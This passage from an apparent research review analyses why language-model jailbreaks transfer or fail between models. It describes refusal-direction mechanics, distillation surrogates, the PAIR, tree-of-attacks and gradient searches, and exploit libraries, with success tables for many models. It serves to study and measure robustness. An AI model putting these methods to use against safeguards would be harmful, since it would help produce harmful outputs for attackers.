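Another approach is to examine what an exploit does inside a model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each one. It revises these lists layer by layer before producing the next token. These lists are the model's internal representation of the text, and researchers treat each one as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Inputs that the model processes similarly tend to lie close together.

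The refusal direction is an arrow *v* in this space, pointing from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, and researchers can measure how far any input lies along it. A single direction is a simplification, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it does not capture all of refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), removing the direction made all four reasoning models tested comply more often, but refusal was harder to separate from their general abilities than in ordinary chat models.

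Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to study why some suffixes transfer. They computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four models and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Let *a* be the representation of a request at its last token and *a′* the representation after the suffix is in place. They compared three quantities with the outcome:

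- refusal connectivity, *a* · *v*, or how strongly the request alone activates refusal;
- suffix push, *a* · *v* − *a′* · *v*, or how far the suffix moves the representation away from refusal;
- orthogonal shift, the size of the change from *a* to *a′* in all other directions.

In a regression with all three quantities, suffix push had the largest effect on three of the four models. With the other quantities at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in suffix push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. Requests that strongly activated refusal were harder to attack. This effect was clear on three models, and on Vicuna it was the largest of the three effects. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two.

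Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5 percent of the variation in transfer. A suffix computed for one topic can therefore work on an unrelated one, as expected if the suffix mainly weakens refusal in general.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on one model. For suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5, push and connectivity had effects in the same directions as they did within one model, and an increase of one standard deviation in push roughly quadrupled the odds of success. Too few suffixes moved from Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2 worked to show any significant effect.

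Correlation with push is also weaker evidence of a cause than it appears, because the researchers measured push just before the model began its reply, when a model that was about to comply would already show less refusal. They therefore tried changing the quantities directly. Rewording requests to activate refusal more strongly made them harder to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Altering the search to favour suffixes with a larger push raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at the best of six settings. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts. These gains are in the predicted direction, but they leave most of the difference between good and bad suffixes unexplained.

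### Similar representations and the secrecy of weights

An input that suppresses refusal in one model might do the same in another if both models represent it similarly. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, sampled ten replies to each input from every model, and had a judge score each reply out of 1. An input's strength on the source model was its average score across the ten replies. It counted as successful on the target model if the best of the ten replies scored at least 0.5.

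To compare two models' representations, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. The similarity of the two models was the overlap between their lists, from 0 for no prompts in common to 1 for identical lists.

Inputs that were strong on the source were more likely to succeed on the target, and strength was a better predictor when the models were more similar. No highly similar pair showed a weak relationship, but some dissimilar pairs showed a strong one. The pattern was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This result is about how well success on one model predicts success on another, not the transfer rate, so a pair could score highly even if few inputs worked on the target.

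The researchers then made three pairs of models more similar through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers. They trained each surrogate on its target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and on the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. They never used the target's answers to harmful requests. Training Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, and the similarity of the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Transfer increased in all three pairs, both for the existing jailbreaks and for new exploits computed on the surrogate.

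This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone, although distillation also changes things other than similarity. Comparing these surrogates with ones trained on a third model's answers would show how much of the gain depends on imitating the target.

The finding weakens the case for relying on secret weights. Secrecy prevents an attacker from running a search directly on the target, but the target's ordinary answers reveal something about how it represents text, and an attacker could collect those answers without sending any suspicious requests. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on safeguards trained into the weights, and recommend separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs.

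Secrecy may protect even less when a developer builds a private model from a public one. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained a predictor on the representations of a public Llama 2 model to tell which jailbreaks would transfer to versions that other developers might create by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). The predictor was right about 75 percent of the time on a previously unseen version. Secrecy may still offer some protection, however. The targets in the distillation experiment were open-weight models, and the low transfer rates to the most robust closed models suggest that an approximate surrogate often isn't good enough.

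### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Some attack methods change a model's input, while others change the numbers inside the model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this difference determines whether an exploit is likely to transfer. All text models take text as input, so a text exploit is the same input to each of them. But each model has its own internal space, so the same list of numbers can mean different things in different models. They proposed the distinction to explain why earlier researchers had failed to transfer image exploits between models that read both images and text.

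They illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output. The first represents an input *x* as *φ*(*x*) and computes its output as *w* · *φ*(*x*). The second rotates every representation and applies the same rotation to *w*, so the rotations cancel. Any change to *x* affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a fixed vector *δ* to the representation, the first network's output changes by *w* · *δ* and the second's by *w* · *Qδ*, where *Q* is the rotation.

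For a random rotation and the most damaging *δ* of a given size, the second network's change is as likely to go in the opposite direction to the first network's as in the same direction. Its average size is about √(2/(*πH*)) times the first network's, where *H* is the number of dimensions, or about 1.2 percent with 4,096 dimensions. The two networks have exactly the same weakness, but an attack expressed in one network's coordinates almost never works on the other.

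The researchers tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Alterations to the images worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were made on, or slightly less well. Alterations to the internal representations mostly failed on the other classifiers. They occasionally worked at the first layer, where the representations may not yet have diverged much.

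The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. Soft prompts computed on one model rarely worked on independently developed models, but they often worked across 13 versions of a single Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for any two of these versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search for soft prompts gave very different results from one run to the next, which limits what can be concluded from the failures.

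The distinction explains why an attack on a model's internal numbers should usually fail on other models, but not why so many text exploits also fail. Hardly any of the suffixes that Ball and colleagues moved from Qwen to Llama 3.2 worked, even though they were ordinary text. The proof guarantees transfer only between networks that compute the same function, and real models compute different functions.

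### What a low transfer rate reveals

If exploits rarely transfer between two models, the models may have different weaknesses, or they may have the same weakness in different coordinates. The exploits may also fit their source model too closely to work on any other. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing one part of the experiment at a time.

Researchers can test whether an exploit is closely fitted to its source model by keeping the same models and changing the search method. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, found that a common search method placed unnecessary requirements on the source model's reply. Removing them raised the average success rate on seven target models from 18.4 to 50.3 percent for exploits computed on Llama 3, and from 20.5 to 49.9 percent for exploits computed on Llama 2. The targets had not changed, so immunity to this kind of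 exploit cannot explain the earlier low rates.

However, the exploits also became more effective on their source models. On Llama 3, source success rose from 31.5 to 85.2 percent while the ratio of target to source success stayed at about 0.6, so the original exploits may simply have been weak. On Llama 2, source success rose less, from 50.8 to 77.8 percent, and the ratio increased from 0.40 to 0.64. This is better evidence that the original exploits had fitted their source too closely.

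Testing for a difference in coordinates requires access to both models' weights. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, recorded two models' representations of the same prompts and found the rotation that best aligned them. A rotation cannot stretch a space, so it is unlikely to create a refusal direction that the source model lacks. They rotated the refusal direction of Llama 3.1 into Falcon-Mamba, which has a very different architecture, and removed it there. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply rose from 10.5 to 44.0 percent. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5 percent, and removing a random direction gave 9.0 percent. The result was less clear on a third architecture, RWKV-6, where removing the rotated direction gave 54.7 percent but removing a random one gave 32.3 percent.

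Chang and colleagues made the same comparison between models trained on identical data in separate runs. The models' refusal directions were almost at right angles, and removing one model's direction from another had almost no effect. After the direction was rotated, removing it had on average 90 percent of the effect of removing the target's own direction, and it met a criterion set in advance on 11 of 12 models. Yet models from separate runs were the ones that differed in which jailbreaks worked on them. They seem to refuse in a similar way but differ in which prompts activate refusal strongly. In a further comparison of 72 pairs, the model with the weaker refusal signal on a prompt tended to be more vulnerable. The correlation between the difference in signal and the difference in vulnerability was 0.575.

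Chang and colleagues do not claim that the rotated direction is the target's own. Some rotated directions closely aligned with one of the target's directions had less effect than others that were only loosely aligned. A failed rotation would be even harder to interpret, because the models might refuse in different ways or the alignment might be poor.

Different weaknesses are the more likely explanation for failed transfer when an exploit works reliably on its source, several versions of the search fail to improve transfer, and a well-fitted rotation carries over other information but not refusal. For image classifiers, another test is to train a new classifier on the altered images. If the new classifier learns nothing about the real classes, as with Nakkiran's alterations, the exploit probably depends on peculiarities of its source.

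Even a successful rotation does not show that one text will defeat both models. The researchers removed refusal by editing the weights or internal activity, but an attacker who can only send text has to find words that weaken refusal in each model, and those words may differ between models.

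## Running the same search again on each model

When an old exploit fails on a new model, the attacker can rerun the search that produced it, this time scoring every candidate on the new model. Researchers measure shared susceptibility by the rerun success rate, which is the share of requests for which a rerun on the new model finds an exploit within a fixed budget.

### Three search procedures

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses one language model, the attacker model, to write prompts for another, the target. PAIR needs no access to the target's weights. The attacker model starts with a request and a general instruction to find wording that gets the target to comply. It proposes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge marks the reply as a success or a failure.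 After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, assesses what to improve, and proposes a revision. The target sees each prompt without the earlier ones. The loop stops at the first success or after a set number of rounds. Very long searches did worse because the attacker model began to repeat itself, so PAIR runs many short searches in parallel.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) adds branching and pruning to this loop. In each round, the attacker model writes several revisions of every remaining prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that no longer ask for what the original request did. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. The search ends if a reply scores 10. Otherwise, only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, and the search stops when it reaches its maximum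 depth. PAIR is the special case with one branch and no pruning.

Zou and colleagues used gradient search over tokens to compute suffixes in 2023. This search scores candidates by the target's internal computation instead of its replies. It starts with the request and an arbitrary string of tokens. It then uses the model's weights to calculate how likely the model is to begin a compliant answer, and to estimate how replacing each token would change that likelihood. These estimates are rough because a token, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't change by a small amount. The search therefore tests a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats the process for a set number of rounds. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, this took about 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR used at most 90. An attacker can run gradient search directly only on an open-weight model.

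### What a fresh search gains from the new model

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats all such methods as versions of one loop, which proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates its next proposals. Running the loop on a new model changes the scores, and therefore which candidates are kept. In the earlier example of chatbots A and B, the search kept *x* because A complied with it. A search on B would score *x* as a failure and continue, and it could succeed only by finding an input that worked on B.

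The target's replies can also guide the revisions. If B refuses one part of a prompt but complies with the rest, the attacker model can change the part that B refused. Gradient search can guide revisions even when B refuses outright, because it measures small changes in the likelihood of compliance that don't appear in the reply.

But a fresh search also has an advantage that has nothing to do with guidance, which is that it makes many attempts. Suppose each new proposal has a 3 percent chance of working on B, independently of the others. A single old exploit with the same chance will almost certainly fail. The chance that at least one of 90 proposals works is

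1 − 0.97⁹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

The attacker in this calculation uses B's replies only to recognise success. Real proposals are less independent than the calculation assumes, since some requests are harder than others, but the effect is still large enough to matter.

Much of these methods' success seems to come early. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second query of a search, with diminishing returns after that. In tree of attacks, the attacker model writes its first round of proposals before the target has replied. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a version of tree of attacks on three Anthropic models, and on all three the first round produced more successes than any later round. It accounted for 247 of 477 successes on Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1, so about half of the successes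 on those two models came without any feedback from the target.

Choosing among several revisions in each round accounts for some of the rest. On GPT-4 Turbo, the full tree search succeeded on 84 percent of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues also ran the search without branching, repeating it up to 40 times per request to make up for the smaller number of prompts. This version averaged more queries, 33.1, but succeeded on only 48 percent of requests.

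### PAIR's reruns and transfers compared

Chao and colleagues measured both reruns and transfers using the same models, 100 requests and judge. The figures come from a 2024 revision of their 2023 paper, and the models are long out of date, but the results are still useful as a worked comparison.

The published rerun and transfer rates have different denominators. When PAIR was rerun on GPT-4, it succeeded on 48 percent of all 100 requests, or 48 requests. The transfer rate from Vicuna to GPT-4 was 27 percent, but this is a share of the 88 exploits that had worked on Vicuna, so the old exploits broke GPT-4 on about 24 requests. The table converts all the transfer rates in this way.

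| Target model | Fresh search (of 100 requests) | Exploits from Vicuna (of 88) | Exploits from GPT-4 (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88 | – | 34 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 24 | – |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini Pro is the clearest example of low transfer with high shared susceptibility. Only 22 of the Vicuna exploits worked on it, but a fresh search succeeded on 73 requests. On GPT-3.5, the fresh search did only slightly better than the transferred exploits, with 51 successes compared with 46. On Llama 2 and the two Claude models, both figures were close to zero, so these models also had low susceptibility to PAIR within its search budget.

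The comparison favours the fresh search, because each old exploit got one try and PAIR got up to 90. On GPT-4, successful searches took 23.7 queries on average. Letting the attacker try dozens of old exploits for each request would probably narrow the gap. A real attacker could also combine the two methods, trying the old exploit first, which takes one query, and running a fresh search on any request where it fails. The combined success rate on GPT-4 would then be at least 48 percent.

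All of these counts are probably too low. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as their judge because it rarely labeled harmless replies as jailbreaks. Compared with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 examples, it mislabeled 7 percent of the harmless replies and missed 47 percent of the jailbreaks. Because the same judge scored both reruns and transfers, the comparison between them is more reliable than either figure alone.

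### A wider gap with tree search

Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the exercise with tree of attacks on 50 requests. The search on Vicuna succeeded on 49 of them, so the denominators here, 49 and 50, are almost equal.

| Target model | Fresh search (of 50 requests) | Exploits from Vicuna (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 49 | 12 |
| Gemini Pro | 48 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42 | 16 |
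| GPT-3.5 | 38 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30 | 4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 0 |

The fresh search broke GPT-4 on 45 of the 50 requests, although only 7 of the 49 exploits had transferred to it. Transfer alone would therefore have made GPT-4 look much safer than Vicuna. On Claude 3 Opus, the fresh search also did far better than transfer, but it needed an average of 116 queries per request, about four times as many as on GPT-4. If an operator had cut the attacker off after 30 queries, the difference between the two models would have been larger.

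The rerun rate also depends on details that differ between studies, and gradient search is an extreme case. Mehrotra and colleagues give it a success rate of 54 percent on Llama 2, taken from an earlier version of the PAIR study. In the revised version, which used a different set of requests and a different judge, the rate is 2 percent. On Vicuna the corresponding figures are 98 and 56 percent. The lower rate on Llama 2 agrees better with the failed direct searches that Meade and colleagues reported for models with preference training.

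### Do these searches break every model?

Whether the search succeeds on each model depends partly on what counts as breaking a model. The search might find an exploit for at least one request, or for most requests. It might also find a universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that works across many harmful requests to one model, though it may not work on any other model.

PAIR broke six of its seven targets on at least one request, but only three of them on more than half of requests. On Claude 2 it failed on all 100 requests. A search with a true success rate of 3 percent would do that about one time in twenty, so Claude 2 may still be slightly susceptible to PAIR but is unlikely to be highly susceptible. Tree of attacks broke every target at least once, but succeeded on only two of 50 requests to Llama 2. Neither method, on its stated budget, supports the claim that automated search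 breaks every model, if that means it is likely to succeed on the particular request an attacker cares about.

A later study, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), reported an overall attack success rate of 97.14 percent, which looks closer to universal. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, attacked nine target models in conversations of up to ten turns. The targets saw the whole conversation, unlike PAIR's targets. Three judge models scored the replies for harm from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success.

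This figure is the share of requests, 68 out of 70, on which at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target reached the top score. It is not the chance of breaking a given model. The rates for individual targets, each pooled over the four attackers, ranged from 2.86 to 90 percent. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply on 63 requests, GPT-4o on 43, o4-mini on 24 and Claude 4 Sonnet on two. The other eight targets together added only five requests to DeepSeek-V3's 63.

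The conversations made a difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest share of top-scoring replies, at only three of 70.

The attackers varied as widely as the targets. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score against at least one target on 90 percent of requests, and Qwen3 235B did so on 12.86 percent. Qwen often failed for reasons unrelated to the target's defences. It disclosed its strategy to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. Chao and colleagues had found a smaller difference between attackers with PAIR, which succeeded on 88 percent of requests to Vicuna with Mixtral as the attacker model and on 69 percent with GPT-3.5. A failed search can thus mean that the target is robust or that the attacker was poor, and we can't determine which from the success rate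 alone.

### Results for models of 2026

Two tests from 2026 used much newer models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of four models that were current in July. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that ran it, collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and built a toolkit that combines them. The toolkit drew 1,000 combinations at random, and human experts guided the assembly of another 500. The researchers tested these on requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive threats, and about cyberattacks. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of these domains.

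| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The same procedure with the same budget thus gave opposite results on models on the market at the same time. The experts did not tailor their combinations to any one model, and FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four. Since 385 and 231 total 616, at least 116 of the 500 combinations must have been universal jailbreaks on both Grok and Gemini, though possibly in different domains. An attacker who had already searched one of these two models would often not need to run a second search on the other.

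The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are not conclusive. Timm and colleagues excluded any method that revises an attack based on the target's replies, which rules out PAIR, tree of attacks and gradient search. The toolkit can also produce more than 100 million combinations. If 0.3 percent of them, or more than 300,000, were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about one time in twenty. The expert-guided zeros are stronger evidence, because on the other two models the experts' combinations were more than ten times as likely to work as random ones.

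In FAR.AI's test, finding a universal jailbreak with the toolkit cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's summary of the test, estimates that finding one for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. It also claims that every frontier model can be broken at some price. That may be true, but for these two models the test established only a minimum price for one kind of attack.

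Franco tested Fable 5, its predecessor Opus 4.8 and its successor Fable 5.1 with searches that use feedback. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
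| Tree of attacks | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | 7.7 | 4.7 | – |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed transformations of the text | 0.2 | 0.04 | – |

Tree search drew harmful replies from Fable 5 on 393 requests, although the model withstood every combination in FAR.AI's test. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI looked for attacks that work on most requests in a few heavily defended domains, while Franco counted single successes across ten broad categories of harm. In cybersecurity, which both tests covered, tree search succeeded on only four requests to Fable 5, or 0.6 percent.

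The differences between the rows also support the idea that a new search finds exploits that a set of old tricks misses. Fixed transformations almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 in about 47,000 attempts on each. Tree search, which could choose and revise its wording, succeeded about 50 times as often on Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times as often on Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, however, a single persuasive rewording did nearly as well as a full search.

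These rates are far below the 60 percent or more that tree of attacks achieved on most models in the original study. Better safety training is a likely reason, but Franco's search also ran for fewer rounds, used different requests, and was scored by a panel of judges, which is harder to satisfy than a single judge. For tree search and persuasion together, the rate on Opus 4.8 fell from 10.4 percent when one judge's vote was enough to 1.4 percent when all five had to agree.

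The three models also differed in how often they replied. Across tree search and persuasion, Opus 4.8 replied to 91 percent of attempts and Fable 5 to 56 percent. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both, 10.1 and 9.7 percent. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes mostly from not replying. But an attacker gains as little from silence as from a refusal, so success rates over all attempts better show how much an attacker can achieve with a given budget.

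The models were all susceptible to the same attack method, at similar overall rates, but they tended to fail on different requests. Tree search succeeded on 11.4 percent of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but on only 0.6 percent of those to Fable 5 and 1.1 percent of those to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was weaker than the others on requests about psychological manipulation and white-collar crime. The choice of model would therefore matter to an attacker who wants help with a particular cyberattack, but much less to one who wants any harmful output.

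The increase in success from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 calls for some caution because Franco replaced the attacker model between the two rounds of testing and, for tree search, also the model that scored replies during the search. A stronger attacker could make Fable 5.1 look more vulnerable than Fable 5 even if it is not. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised the success of persuasion and tree search by similar factors, whereas persuasion became about 18 times as successful and tree search less than twice as successful. This is a reasonable argument that Fable 5.1 has a real weakness to persuasion, but it does little to establish whether the smaller change under tree search is real. All three models come from one developer, so the results do not show how well the same search would work on other companies' models.

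### Attackers who can change their method

If an approach fails, human experts can drop it, combine it with another or invent a new one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests in which the institute's experts attacked the safeguards of leading AI systems and found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Under these attacks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have.

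The institute compared how long experts needed to break two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

This progress was uneven. Some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks, and systems that were hard to break on biological misuse were often much easier to break on other subjects. Open-weight models were even harder to protect, because anyone who holds the weights can easily remove the trained tendency to refuse and switch off any separate filters. General ability was also a weak predictor of robustness. In data from the 2025 agent competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge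 explained only about 10 percent of the variation. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

Defences proposed in papers have fared no better than deployed systems. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences by adapting their searches to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of these defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing power it would take to defeat it.

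A fixed procedure on a fixed budget does not break every model. PAIR found no jailbreak for Claude 2, and FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers who were free to adapt broke every system in the tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Nasr and colleagues. Good safeguards in those tests increased the work required. If a defender uses several models and the attacker can use a different jailbreak on each, the hours of work add instead of multiplying. For example, if a universal jailbreak takes 7 hours of expert work on each of two models, breaking both takes about 14 hours.

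## What counts as the same attack method

The estimate of 14 hours to break two models assumes that nothing the attacker learned on the first model helps with the second. In practice, attackers reuse sentences, templates, collections of old exploits and general ideas. Whether two models are broken by "the same attack" depends on how much the attacker may change the attack between them.

### From a fixed string to trying anything

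| Attack | What stays the same on the next model | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | The whole input | Nothing |
| Template with one slot | The wording around the slot | The request in the slot |
| Library of exploits | A set of inputs | Which input the attacker sends |
| Named strategy | A general idea, such as claiming urgency | All the wording |
| Trained attacker model | The attacker model's weights | The inputs it writes |
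| Search algorithm | The rules for proposing, scoring and revising | Every input, in response to the target |
| "Try anything" | Nothing | Everything |

The first row of the table covers transfer rates, and the sixth covers reruns of PAIR or tree of attacks. The attacker generally has more freedom in lower rows, so success on a second model is easier and is weaker evidence of what the two models have in common.

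Templates are close to fixed strings. After the 2025 competition, the organisers reused one template, changing only the request in its slot. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the template worked on 58 percent of target behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33 percent on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

The organisers of the 2026 competition grouped similar successful attacks. They used a language model to represent each attack as a vector, linked attacks whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and kept groups that covered at least three scenarios. This produced five groups. The largest contained 63 near-identical attacks from one participant. These worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. The other four groups had 6 to 19 attacks each.

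The group's 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of nine models and 21 scenarios. The group leaves out failed attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from it. But one person's template clearly worked far beyond the model and scenario where it started. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* adds that successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time participants discovered widely reusable templates.

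Named strategies are harder to define. The organisers had AI models label the strategies in every submission, then reduced the labels to a list of 27. Success rates ranged from 1.6 to 4.3 percent across these strategies, compared with 0.5 to 8.5 percent across target models. An average attempt combined about four strategies, which blurs the differences between them. Model families shared some of their most effective strategies but not all. One strategy ranked near the top for Claude, GPT and open-weight models, and a second did so for Claude and GPT, but the open-weight models were more susceptible to others that did not rank highly overall.

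A model trained to write attacks is a general procedure, but like many fixed exploits, it can work best on models closely related to the one it was trained against. *SALSA* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers collected successful suffixes and trained a model to generate new ones, which is quicker than running a search for each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested an attacker model that had learned to write suffixes against Llama 3 8B. With 1,000 tries per request, it succeeded on every request to the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 75 percent of requests to GPT-4.1 mini. Random small changes to the text, which involve no training on any model, succeeded on 98 percent of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 93 percent of requests to GPT-4.1 mini.

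### Ten tries from a library

An attacker with a library of old exploits can try them one after another. Suppose each has a 0.3 probability of working on a new model. If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of ten works is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Every exploit in this library has a low transfer rate, yet the library almost always succeeds.

Dependence between the tries lowers this figure. One cause of dependence is similarity between exploits. If the ten are minor variations on two templates, and all the variations on a template work or fail together, the attacker effectively has two tries. The probability of success is then 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

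Another cause is that some requests are harder than others. Feng and colleagues assume that the probability of success per try varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, *α* and *β*, and its average is *α*/(*α* + *β*). The probability that *N* tries all fail on a randomly chosen request can be written as

*β*/(*α* + *β*) × (*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1) × … × (*β* + *N* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *N* − 1).

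The table applies this formula to ten tries. The average probability per try is 0.3 in every row, and only the variation between requests changes.

| Variation in difficulty | *α* + *β* | Probability that ten tries succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 0.97 |
| Slight | 10 | 0.91 |
| Large | 1 | 0.62 |
| Nearly all or nothing | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Each failure is evidence that the request is hard, so the next try is less likely to succeed. In the third row, the first try succeeds with probability 0.3. After one failure the probability is 0.15, and after nine it is 0.03.

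In the 2025 benchmark, a single try with an exploit from a fixed library broke between 20 and 60 percent of behaviors, depending on the model. Ten tries broke close to 100 percent on most models. If the tries were independent, ten of them would raise 20 percent to 89 percent and 60 percent to more than 99.9 percent, so the exploits behaved roughly as if they were independent. The organisers had sampled them from many source models, which probably helped keep them varied.

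The organisers tested some exploits on the same models those exploits came from, which raises the success rate. But the library was also effective against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition and so supplied none of the exploits. A model can therefore resist most individual exploits and still be broken by an attacker who tries existing ones without searching for new ones.

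Even a single search produces a library of candidates. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) compares sending the target only the candidate that scored best on a surrogate with sending all of them. Sending all of them significantly increased success, because a candidate's score on the surrogate only roughly predicts its effect on the target.

### When any attempt is allowed

Some methods use almost no information about the target. The method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) makes random changes to a request and sends the results until one works. The researchers found no significant relationship between the successful changes and the content of the request, and the target models could not distinguish successful inputs from unsuccessful ones. An attacker who moves to another model could reuse the procedure, but would probably have learned nothing about which changes to make.

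An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model. An earlier study had sampled one reply to each request and counted 31 percent as successes. Sampling 50 replies to each, with more randomness, gave 83 percent. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88 percent with about as many tries. But many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, so some of the counted successes were ordinary answers to acceptable questions.

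If a model has any chance of complying on each independent try, an attacker with unlimited tries will eventually succeed. Any two models are therefore both susceptible to "trying anything" unless at least one of them is perfectly safe. To be more informative than that, a claim of shared susceptibility has to specify the procedure, the budget and the judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published comparison that allowed two attack methods different numbers of replies per request. It reported a success rate of 89 percent for one method and 31 percent for gradient search. But the first method succeeded on a request if at least one of 392 replies was harmful, while gradient search got only one reply. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per reply has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

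The judge can also create a difference between models that are equally vulnerable. Let *s* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

*t* · *s* + *f* · (1 − *s*).

In one example, two models both have a true failure rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the replies from each. But the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models, so their measured failure rates are 60 and 46 percent.

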